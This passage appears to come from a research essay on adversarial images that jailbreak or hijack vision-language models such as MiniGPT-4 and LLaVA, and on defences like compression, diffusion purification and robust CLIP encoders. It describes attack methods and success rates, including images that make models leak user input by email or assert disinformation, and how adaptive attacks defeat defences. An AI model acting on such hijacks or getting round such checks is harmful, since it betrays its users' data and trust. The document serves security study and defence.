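| Adversarial image, no budget | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

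The images had effects far beyond the subjects of the 66 sentences. None of the sentences concerned crime, but when Qi and colleagues asked 100 times for instructions for a murder, the model refused 70 per cent of the time with the ordinary panda image and complied 78 per cent of the time with the altered one. The model also generated attacks on religious groups and disabled people, whom the sentences had not mentioned.

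In the first row, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the requests in two categories, so the attack broke a weak safeguard. The percentages imply that the last column is based on only three instructions, or 30 answers per row, so its variation may be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which they considered the best-aligned open language model of the time. They gave it text openings designed to provoke toxic continuations, and the attack raised the share of toxic outputs from 9.2 to 52.3 per cent. They also tried 1,000 further harmful prompts on MiniGPT-4. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4 per cent of the answers without the attack and 20.7 to 24.7 per cent with it. This effect is smaller than in the hand-judged results, although Qi and colleagues warn that such tools miss a lot of harmful text. They call the image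 "universal" because it helps with many kinds of request, but it does not work every time.

### Why a narrow target had a broad effect

Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a task without changing its weights. The developer instead optimises the input that precedes the user's text, and the result can rival retraining. In MiniGPT-4, a picture becomes 32 vectors in front of the user's question, so optimising the picture is technically the same operation. On this account, the 66 sentences act as a few examples of how a model behaves without restraints, and the picture shifts the model towards behaving that way in general, whatever the user requests.

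This explanation by analogy is plausible, and the broad results fit it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that once a model has begun its answer with harmful words, it tends to continue that way without further intervention from the attacker. This tendency may also contribute.

The text version of the attack used the same 66 sentences and the same number of steps, but replaced the picture with 32 freely chosen tokens (words or parts of words). Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the search has to shortlist replacements and test which ones help. This took about twelve times as much computation. The search space is also smaller, with about 10^128 possible texts compared with 10^362,507 possible pictures.

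Even so, the text fitted the 66 sentences less well than the most tightly restricted image did. In the crime category, the model complied less often when given the text than when given the ordinary panda image. Qi and colleagues did not claim that this would always hold, since better search methods might narrow the gap.

### Measuring the worst case

Carlini and colleagues were interested in alignment itself. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves well with ordinary users still behaves well on the worst input anyone could construct, and they mostly did not care who would construct it. Carlini later said in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that models look aligned "when you look at them naturally", but that people want alignment in the worst case.

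Carlini and colleagues first tested two text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which almost always failed to make Vicuna produce chosen toxic words. The better one succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time, when it could use 30 tokens. This could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were poor, and the researchers found a way to tell which.

Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on puzzles they knew had solutions. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, nearly always follows "Barack" with "Obama", but a few rare preceding texts make it write something else, such as a closing bracket. The researchers found such cases by brute force, trying up to a million short texts for each, and then set the two attacks to find any text with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1 per cent. ARCA still solved only 30.6 per cent with ten times as many tokens,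 so the failure of such attacks does not show that a model is safe.

Images provided a stronger test. Starting from random noise and taking at most 500 steps, the attacks made MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter produce the chosen toxic content in every attempt. LLaVA required the smallest image changes. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the average distortions it reports differ by a factor of only three to five.

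This 100 per cent is not comparable with the rates in the table above. Carlini and colleagues counted a success whenever the chosen word appeared anywhere in the output. In one of their text tests, they counted a response in which Vicuna swore at the user, said it was joking and offered to help. Qi and colleagues attempted the harder task of making one image work with requests it was not optimised for.

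Carlini and colleagues conjectured from the two results that a better text attack could also make aligned models misbehave. The images had produced inputs to the language model that caused misbehavior, and existing text searches were too weak to rule out words that would do the same. Zou and colleagues soon supported the conjecture by publishing a text attack in July 2023 that jailbroke aligned models. Bailey and colleagues used that attack as their point of comparison.

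### Image hijacks

An image that makes a model swear mostly embarrasses its developer. Bailey and colleagues set out to show that an image could control what a model does, including against the interests of the person using it. Their general method, behaviour matching, starts from a target behaviour *B*, a rule that assigns a desired output to each user request *c*. It then searches for one picture that makes the model *M* follow the rule over a whole collection *C* of requests:

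$$\hat{x} = \underset{x}{\arg\min} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

Here ℒ is the loss against the desired output. For two of the attacks, *C* was a public set of 52,000 ordinary instructions. Optimising over so many requests makes the image work on requests it has never been paired with.

Some behaviours are hard to specify with example answers. If an attacker wants the model to act as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, a list of desired answers to ordinary requests would contain little to learn from, because few of those requests involve the tower. Prompt matching solves this by using the model's own outputs as the training target. Bailey and colleagues put a false statement about the tower in front of each request as text and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to every possible next word. They then optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities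 without the text. The false statement may slightly shift the probabilities even when it leaves the answer to an unrelated question unchanged, and the optimisation can use these shifts.

They tried four attacks on LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat:

| Attack | What counted as success | ε = 16/255 | Best image | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific string | The output is exactly the attacker's sentence, which directs the user to a malicious site | 99% | 100% | 13.5% |
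| Leak context | The output is a valid command to email the user's input to the attacker | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Jailbreak | The model makes a reasonable effort to fulfil a harmful request | 92% | 92% | 82% |
| Disinformation | The answer is consistent with the tower being in Rome | 10% | 85% | Not tested |

Bailey and colleagues summarise this as success above 80 per cent for all four types, and call the images barely perceptible. Both descriptions are accurate for the first three attacks, but the fourth, the disinformation image, did not meet both at once. It reached 85 per cent, on a test of 20 questions, only when the attacker could change the picture without limit. With that unlimited version, the model did more than repeat a sentence, since it named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

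With no limit on the size of the perturbation, the jailbreak success rate was 64 per cent, well below the 92 per cent at ε = 16/255 and also below the text attack's rate. This resembles one of the 2018 warning signs, a larger budget that does not raise the success rate. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the optimised images made the model produce the agreeable opening words that the optimisation rewarded, but not answer the question. Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models* that the lowest loss does not guarantee the most effective attack. A better search might therefore have achieved higher jailbreak rates than those reported in 2023.

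### What each team released

Qi and colleagues released nearly all their materials. Their public repository contains attack code for all three models they tested and finished adversarial images at several perturbation budgets. It also links to a web page running MiniGPT-4, where anyone could try the images without installing anything. According to the preprint, the repository also includes the 66 sentences and the 40 test instructions.

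The researchers say they redacted the toxic output in the paper to make the demonstration less offensive. They also replaced the names of the targeted groups with placeholders. These changes were a courtesy to readers and would not have slowed an attacker, who could get the full output by running the code.

Qi and colleagues base their claim to "responsible disclosure" on their discussion of mitigations. This is an unusual use of the term, since their ethics statement mentions no advance notice to the developers of the three models. The mitigations were filters for harmful requests and answers, and a program that cleans the image before the model processes it. The program worked well against images not designed to survive it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures protect only hosted models. Someone who has downloaded a model can leave them out.

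In the 2024 conference version, Qi and colleagues add the argument that publishing the details helps more people understand the problem and develop countermeasures. As evidence, they point to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the version of GPT-4 that reads images. They say OpenAI cited their work there, had confirmed similar threats in private tests and added protections before release. If so, OpenAI learned something useful from the paper, but this does not settle whether finished images belonged in the repository.

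Bailey and colleagues released their code and posted an interactive demo on a project page. In their impact statement, they explain that attacks on open models matter because closed models may share the weakness and many applications run on open ones. They end the statement by warning would-be defenders about obfuscated gradients. Carlini and colleagues replaced swear words with asterisks in the body of their paper but printed uncensored samples in the appendix. They considered the harm slight because the models were small, gave poor criminal advice, and produced insults no worse than what anyone can find online.

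### Policy hopes and the doubt about the threat model

Bailey and colleagues announced their work in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They hoped AI companies would compete on robustness, since it is measurable and already matters in practice. They also hoped outside auditors would test both the underlying models and the products built on them. Auditors might also look for dangerous abilities by trying to train an image that brings them out. The team suggested that courts or regulators assigning liability for harm caused by AI might have to consider whether an image had hijacked the system.

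Qi and colleagues were worried by a proposal from Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, that the EU's AI Act could promote and standardise training methods such as RLHF. Their attack got past a model trained this way. They argued that safety training on text does not protect a model's image input "for free", and that rules should leave room for methods to change.

Readers of the forum post argued at length about whether heavy compression would stop the attacks. One commenter raised the more basic objection that most people in AI safety agree adversarial images are an unsolved problem, and that those who doubt the value of this research tend to question its threat model (its assumptions about who would attack and how).

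Making a jailbreak image requires the model's weights, and someone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals without a special image. Against a closed model, the attacker has to rely on transfer, meaning that an image made using one model also works on another. Qi and colleagues saw some transfer among their three open models, but Bailey and colleagues saw none to a model they had not trained on.

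The reply in the forum post is that future AI agents will read unfiltered material from the internet, hold private data such as a user's email history, and take actions such as sending messages or buying things. The threat is then prompt injection, in which an honest and careful user's assistant may load a stranger's picture. If the assistant runs on an open model, the stranger can download the same weights and use them to prepare the picture in advance. Retraining a private copy would not change the user's assistant, so the objection that works against jailbreaks does not apply here.

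I find no comparable answer to the other doubt, whether the attack works under the conditions such a stranger would face.

Bailey and colleagues tested part of it by letting the attacker control only a square patch of the image, as an advertiser might control part of a web page in a screenshot. With the patch in a fixed position, the attack that leaks the user's input succeeded 79 per cent of the time when the patch covered about 13 per cent of the picture, and 4 per cent of the time when it covered 7 per cent. When the patch could appear anywhere, the attack never succeeded with a patch covering half the picture, and succeeded only 36 per cent of the time with one covering four-fifths. The assistant was also hypothetical, as the experiments checked whether the model wrote a valid email command but had no email program to carry it out.

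## Compressing or cleaning the image before the model sees it

When Bailey and colleagues announced their image hijacks on the Alignment Forum, a commenter suggested compressing every image heavily before a model processes it. The idea seems sensible because lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards detail that people don't notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden puts the perturbation in that same detail, so a good compressor should remove it.

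Another commenter replied that *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* had already dealt with this in 2018, when its attacks cut the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' image filters from about 60 per cent to zero. The commenter added that researchers would know by now if compression were enough. An advocate of compression then offered to bet about $2,000 on a system combining every convenient compression method with several models and a consistency check. The advocate would win if, after another year of attacks, the system's robust accuracy was still above 50 per cent on images that did not look obviously corrupted to an average person.

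Nobody appears to have taken the bet. The terms would have needed to be more specific, because the offer named no task or perturbation budget, and 50 per cent means little without them. That score is easy to reach when telling cats from dogs, but very hard when answering questions about photographs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that the open model LLaVA averaged 54.6 per cent on such questions without any attack.

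One of the hijack researchers thought that shrinking an image or adding noise to it might stop small perturbations, but possibly not the moving patches, which had visible large-scale features. The researcher expected attackers to respond with new training schemes. The researcher also noted that LLaVA already accepted only images of about 200 by 200 pixels.

### How far compression gets

The advocate gave the example of compressing a photograph from 500 kilobytes to one, which would still let a chatbot recommend landscaping products. A 1,000-byte file can take about 10^2,408 different forms. That is far fewer than the number of possible uncompressed pictures, but far more than the roughly 10^128 texts available to the text attack by Qi and colleagues. That attack still raised compliance in three of four categories. Severe compression therefore leaves the attacker far fewer images to choose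 from, but still a great many. It may also make the search harder, because compressed pictures change in jumps, as text does.

A recent experiment with robots suggests that compression protects a model much less when the attacker expects it. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked a model that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. They placed a visible patch on the robot's gripper, covering roughly 2 per cent of one camera's picture. The attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the success rate to 2 per cent, but designing the patch with the compression in mind raised it again to 28.7 per cent.

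The patch was easier to stop than the hijack researcher had guessed, at least on this robot. Even against the prepared attacker, compression prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But anyone who relied only on the first test would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 14.

Results for multimodal models are hard to interpret for the same reason. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports that, after JPEG compression, attack images built on MiniGPT-4 still worked on that model 8 per cent of the time with everyday photographs from one collection, 22 per cent with ImageNet pictures and 28 per cent with pictures from a test of reading text in images. If the attacker had prepared for compression, these are respectable results for a defence that takes so little computation, but otherwise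 they are almost meaningless as a security claim.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A more ambitious way to clean a picture is to rebuild it. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise from pictures. In purification, a program deliberately adds random noise to the incoming picture and then has a diffusion model remove it. The first step is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

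Here *x₀* is the incoming picture, η is random noise, and α*ₜ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the picture remains. At a noise level √(1−α*ₜ*) of 0.5, a perturbation δ added by the attacker keeps 87 per cent of its size but is mixed with noise half as strong as the noise from which a diffusion model starts generating a picture. At a level of 0.75, it keeps only 66 per cent. The more noise the program adds, the less the altered picture differs from an unaltered one put through the same step, and the more likely denoising is to produce much the same result from both. Too much noise also destroys the picture's content, so the defender has to find a level in between.

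Qi and colleagues tested a purifier of this kind, DiffPure, on their jailbreak images, using Stable Diffusion as its diffusion model. They gave 1,225 text openings meant to provoke toxic continuations to MiniGPT-4 and ran an automatic detector on the outputs. The detector flagged 34.8 per cent of them when the accompanying image was an ordinary photograph of a panda.

| Adversarial image | No purification | Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.75 |
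|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No budget | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

At the middle level, purification brought every image close to the rate for the ordinary panda photograph. Qi and colleagues conclude that all three levels worked, which is generous for the smallest perturbation, since it kept most of its effect at the lowest and highest levels. It's odd that the smallest perturbation was the hardest to remove, and that the highest noise level removed less of its effect than the middle level did. Some purified images also scored below the ordinary photograph. Qi and colleagues don't report a result for a purified version of that photograph, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from removing the attack and how much from giving the model a different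 picture.

The larger problem is that nobody had designed these images to survive the noise and denoising of purification. Qi and colleagues optimised them only for their effect on MiniGPT-4 when the pixels arrived intact. The test therefore measured how fragile these particular images are, which is useful to know because Qi and colleagues put them in a public repository and a company could expect people to try them. It does not show whether other images within the same budget would get through. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack might defeat the defence.

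### Adaptive attacks on purification

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient through the whole cleaning process, which may run a large network dozens of times. Computing it the ordinary way means keeping the intermediate results of every run in memory, which is often impractical. DiffPure instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory and gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice depends on how well a numerical solver performs. Other researchers fell back on BPDA, which broke the image filters in 2018 by treating a filter as if it did nothing.

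Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found both approaches too weak. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Their attack computes the gradient through a version of the purifier with few steps, which fits in memory, and uses it to approximate the gradient of the full version. It runs 200 steps of projected gradient descent and averages the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. DISCO restores images without a diffusion model, and Lee and Kim could compute its gradient without this approximation.

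| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |

So in 2023, a technique that had exposed weak defences in 2018 made other defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, also overestimated DiffPure's robustness, putting it at 63.6 per cent.

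The paper introducing DiffPure came out in May 2022, and Lee and Kim's came out in March 2023. If someone had entered DiffPure in the forum bet, it would have started well above 50 per cent and lost within a year.

DiffPure still kept about as much accuracy as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had in the 2018 tests at the same budget, though the underlying networks differ. It probably would not keep that much against a better attack, so the 46.8 per cent is best read as an upper limit. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a method that processes the purifier in segments to recover its full gradient, and claims to be the first fully adaptive attack on this kind of purification. *ADBM* (2024) calls the previous tests of DiffPure, including Lee and Kim's, insufficient because a gradient through a shortened purifier is not the full gradient.

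These figures come from tests of a classifier on thumbnails. The same attack on a multimodal model with a purifier would require computing the gradient through both together, which takes more memory but no new method.

### Random transformations

Purification is random because it adds noise. Other defences rely on randomness more directly, and attackers usually counter the randomness with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages over many random draws.

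Averaging also works against random compression. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested an attack that combined a BPDA-style gradient with averaging over ten draws on models that label every pixel. Against this attack, randomised JPEG compression and blur improved robustness only marginally, and random colour changes did not improve it at all. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) likewise reports that adaptive attacks defeated all three random defences it tested, including the cropping method of Guo and colleagues.

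Combining many transformations can hide the weakness for longer. The paper introducing the Barrage of Random Transforms reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) attributes this optimistic result to a test that approximated the transformations' gradients badly, and uses exact gradients instead.

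A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere is probably the closest thing to the system in the forum bet. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise to each, takes predictions from several layers of one network, and combines them by a voting rule meant to resist manipulation. Its designers also had unusual evidence of robustness. When they optimised a blank image without limit for "cat", catlike features appeared, as earlier researchers had seen in networks that really were robust.

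Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and reproduced a robust accuracy of 61.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255. They then lowered this figure using techniques that were already in the literature. Running projected gradient descent for 500 steps left 54.0 per cent. Building the adversarial images on a version with a plain average in place of the voting rule, then using them against the real defence, left 32.6 per cent. Averaging over the randomness left 27.5 per cent, and more steps, more draws and a different loss left 11.3 per cent. These results show that the catlike images, though real, were not evidence of security.

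Randomness has a further drawback if an attacker can try again. An image that gets past the random transformation only one time in twenty has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly for this reason. Alternatively, the defender can run the model on many random versions of a picture and average the results. *Stochastic Security* (2020) found that about 150 versions gave stable predictions for its classifier. Randomised smoothing goes further, averaging perhaps a thousand noisy predictions from a specially trained classifier to give a guarantee that holds with high probability. One forum commenter wanted this sort of proof from any new defence. But Qi and colleagues point out that most such guarantees assume a fixed list of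 answers, and they considered the computation prohibitive for large language models.

### The June 2026 result on random noise

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues reported attacks on a version of LLaVA whose image encoder had no special protection. At a budget of 8/255, their strongest attack cut the model's average accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.6 per cent to zero. It also cut the average CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches those that people wrote, from 100.3 to 1.1. Adding random noise to each picture before the model processed it raised both results to about the level of models with retrained encoders, the best of which scored 30.2 per cent on questions and 43.5 on captions. The noise hardly reduced performance on unaltered pictures.

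Malik and colleagues tested the defence against attacks that used EOT to average over the randomness, with a range of noise wide enough to cover what the defence used, and the improvement held. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the attack failed only because it ignored the noise.

The claim is weaker than it first looks. Malik and colleagues say that the result does not extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they offer noise as a practical defence against what they call a black-box attacker. Their use of "black-box" is unusual, since this attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of what happens to the picture before the model receives it. In the EOT test the attacker knew that too, apart from the particular random numbers. It is unclear what more a fully white-box attacker would have, since the attackers of 2018 did not know the random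 numbers in advance either.

The more likely gap is in the strength of the attack. Malik and colleagues describe averaging over "multiple" noisy versions, and their standard attack runs for 100 steps. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 draws per step and several hundred steps to defeat a noisy defence, and found that using too few draws made a large difference. Equal scores are also not evidence of equal robustness here, because the attack could follow the retrained models' gradients directly, while noise obscured the gradient of the defended model.

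Malik and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect. They measured how similar the encoder's vectors for an adversarial image were to those for the original, where 1 means they point the same way. Adding noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. They infer that an adversarial image sits in an unstable region and that noise pushes it back towards normal. This explains the images their attack found well, but a determined attacker would look for images whose vectors change little when noise is added, and the explanation gives no reason to think such images don't exist.

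### What the picture loses

In the forum thread, the compression advocate compared a model that sees compressed pictures to people who are almost legally blind and can still hold long conversations about the objects around them. The comparison seems right for the landscaping question but fails for anything with small print. If a program shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to 224, letters 14 pixels tall become less than 2 pixels tall, which is too small to read. A page of 3,000 characters takes about three kilobytes even as plain text, so a one-kilobyte photograph of it is unlikely to be legible. Thin lines and axis labels on a chart are also lost, because JPEG compression discards fine patterns first.

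Purification with a diffusion model may do more harm than blurring the image, because the diffusion model replaces lost detail with plausible detail. It could turn a smudged 3 on an invoice into a crisp 8, and the model reading the invoice would have no sign of the error.

The published tests provide little evidence about whether cleaning an image destroys small print. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide and contain none. Even so, Lee and Kim found that accuracy on unaltered pictures fell steadily as the purifier added more noise. In one set of results in *ADBM*, going from 100 to 150 noising steps raised robust accuracy from 42.2 to 49.0 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.4 to 87.9 per cent. Malik and colleagues found that noise caused little loss on multimodal tasks, one of which involves reading text in photographs, but a sign in a photograph is much easier to read than a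 spreadsheet.

The loss matters most for assistants that read web pages, documents and screens for their users. Shrinking images also creates a new risk, because attackers can hide a message that appears only after resizing.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would specify what the forum bet left out: a task, a perturbation budget, a rule for scoring open-ended answers, and an attacker who knows everything about the defence except its random numbers. It would include visible patches as well as faint perturbations. The designers would fix the settings before any attack and report performance on unattacked images at those settings, with separate figures for documents, charts and screenshots.

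The attack would follow the gradient through the complete defence wherever memory allows. For purifiers, Lee and Kim recommend projected gradient descent with EOT over AutoAttack, and a shortened purifier only as a fallback. The testers would raise the number of steps and random draws until further increases made no difference, and would publish the results at each setting. They would also try removing components that hinder the attack, as Zhang and colleagues did with the voting rule, and then test the resulting images on the real system.

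They would then have to show that their attack can succeed at all. Zhang and colleagues used a test that retrains the last layer of the defended network so that every picture is sure to have an adversarial version nearby. An adequate attack should find one each time. The attack in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere found one for only 60 per cent of pictures. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks on the same principle, using puzzles they knew had solutions.

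Attacks need checking as well. In the first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, a bug let the total change to an image reach ten times the limit. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, who had designed the defence, found the mistake. The corrected attack saves its finished images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence. If the defence is random, that program should test each image many times and report both how often the attack succeeds on a single attempt and how often it succeeds at least once in, say, a hundred attempts.

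## Training the image encoder to resist perturbations

Cleaning a picture before the model processes it leaves the model itself as vulnerable as before. The alternative is to retrain the part that handles pixels, usually by adversarial training, which was also the basis of the two defences whose claims survived the 2018 tests. It combines two optimisations that pull in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, z, y_i)$$

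Here *xᵢ* is a training picture, *yᵢ* the correct answer and θ the network's weights. The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget. The inner maximization finds the permitted picture with the largest loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on such pictures. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The network therefore learns to withstand the perturbations a short attack can find, but a longer attack may find pictures with a larger loss.

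Adversarially training a whole multimodal model takes a lot of compute, because every attack step runs through the language model too. But *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that most large vision-language models use CLIP as their encoder, so a developer can harden CLIP once and reuse it.

### Robust CLIP

TeCoA, an early method, trained CLIP to label ImageNet pictures correctly under attack. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this method is poorly suited to multimodal models. First, TeCoA fits the encoder to ImageNet's 1,000 category names, which can distort how the encoder represents everything else. Second, its loss depends only on the direction of the encoder's output vector, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily, even though the language model uses both direction and length.

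Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_Org, and trains a new encoder φ with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

This loss is the squared distance between the new encoder's vector for the worst permitted picture *z* and the original encoder's vector for the clean picture *x*. Since *z* may equal *x*, a small loss also means that the vectors for clean pictures have hardly changed, so the projector and language model can stay as they are. Training took about 0.2 per cent of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

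Schlarmann and colleagues put several image encoders into LLaVA and attacked the model with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The fraction after each encoder's name is the budget used in its training. Captioning results are CIDEr scores, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Encoder | Captions: clean / attacked | General questions: clean / attacked | Questions about text in photographs: clean / attacked |
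|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0 | 37.1 / 0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 | 20.7 / 9.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 23.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 |

With the more robust FARE encoder, the model's accuracy on general questions fell by about 6 percentage points on ordinary images but rose by 30 under attack. The loss was greater for reading text, where the model lost a quarter of its ordinary accuracy. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoder by itself to classify satellite pictures, accuracy fell from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent.

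The most impressive result is against attacks that force the model to output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell shares. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 steps per attack. At 4/255 the attack succeeded every time against the original CLIP and never against the FARE encoder trained at that budget. Their abstract overstates this result by claiming that such attacks are "no longer possible" once the encoder has been replaced. Even if the 150 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2 per cent. Malik and colleagues later found that at 8/255 the attack mostly succeeded again.

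FARE also made the jailbreak images of Qi and colleagues less effective. With an unaltered image, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. An adversarial image at 16/255 raised this to 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. At 64/255, the figures were 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness. A jailbreaker who has the weights can also put the original encoder back, so a hardened encoder mainly protects users from adversarial images made by other people.

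### Giving up compatibility with CLIP

FARE is convenient because it trains the new encoder to produce the same vectors as the original CLIP for clean pictures. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become. If CLIP relies on a faint texture to tell two breeds of dog apart, for instance, the new encoder can't simply learn to ignore that texture, because its vectors for clean pictures would then differ from CLIP's.

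Without this constraint, the developer has to train the projector and language model to work with the new encoder. Malik and colleagues devised a cheap test of which encoders are worth the trouble. They take a robust encoder φ_r and learn a single matrix *W* that translates its vectors into those of the original CLIP encoder φ_c, by solving

$$\min_{W}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \Big[\,1-\cos\big(W\phi_r(x),\ \phi_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

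Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers then classify pictures by comparing the translated vectors with CLIP's vectors for category names, and attack this classifier at 1/255. If the classifier still does well, the encoder has kept its robustness and a simple translation can connect its representations of pictures to language.

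Encoders adversarially pretrained on large collections of web pictures and captions did well in the test, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did poorly. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA with two encoders from the better group and one from the worse, and the ranking stayed the same. Three encoders is a small sample, but the gap between the groups was large.

The table gives average results for the full models, with attacks at 8/255. FARE's scores are lower than in the previous table mainly because this attack is stronger, and the mix of tasks also differs.

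| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training data | Captions: clean / attacked | Questions: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0 |
| FARE | ImageNet | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6 / 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | Web pictures and captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 / 34.4 | 45.8 / 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pictures and captions | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |

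AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP encoder. It lost 2.7 percentage points on ordinary questions, less than half of FARE's loss, and answered nearly twice as many questions correctly under attack as FARE did. A larger version matched the original CLIP on clean captions, at 100.0, and scored 44.2 under attack. It also correctly answered 42.3 per cent of questions about text in photographs, against 42.9 per cent for the original, so an encoder can be made robust without losing the ability to read text.

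The results show that these encoders are better, but the reason is less certain. ViT-B/16 was also not tied to CLIP, yet it did worse than FARE, so removing that constraint is not enough. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to large-scale pretraining on images with text, and say that large-scale pretraining on images alone would not be enough. They haven't tested that claim, because their example of image-only training, ViT-B/16, is not large-scale. AdvXL-G offers some indirect support, since it had further adversarial training on ImageNet labels after the web data and did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L.

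They also tried adversarial training on the whole multimodal model. With the original CLIP encoder, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under attack stayed near zero. The encoder was frozen, so the language model had to learn correct answers from vectors that the attack had already scrambled. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same procedure raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent and the attacked caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. The paper reports a clean caption score of 92.1 after this training, but its scores for the two caption collections average 88.8, which would make the drop about 7 points instead of 4.

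All these scores under attack are upper limits, because there is no reason to think the attack used was the strongest possible. Against a simpler attack at the same budget, FARE scored 39.0 on captions and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 64.1. The stronger attack, which tried several reference captions and then attacked the surviving pictures again at higher numerical precision, reduced those scores to 13.0 and 41.6.

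### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Training on pictures with text has also worked well in other studies. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder adversarially from scratch on web-scale data, then trained LLaVA adversarially on top of it. They report that robustness improved on earlier work by about 30 per cent on captions and 20 per cent on questions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used far less data, 100,000 web pictures and their texts. Its encoder averaged 56.1 per cent on 14 sets of clean pictures and 33.6 per cent under attack. The attack had a budget of only 1/255, so even a minimal change to each pixel value lowered the average by over 20 percentage points.

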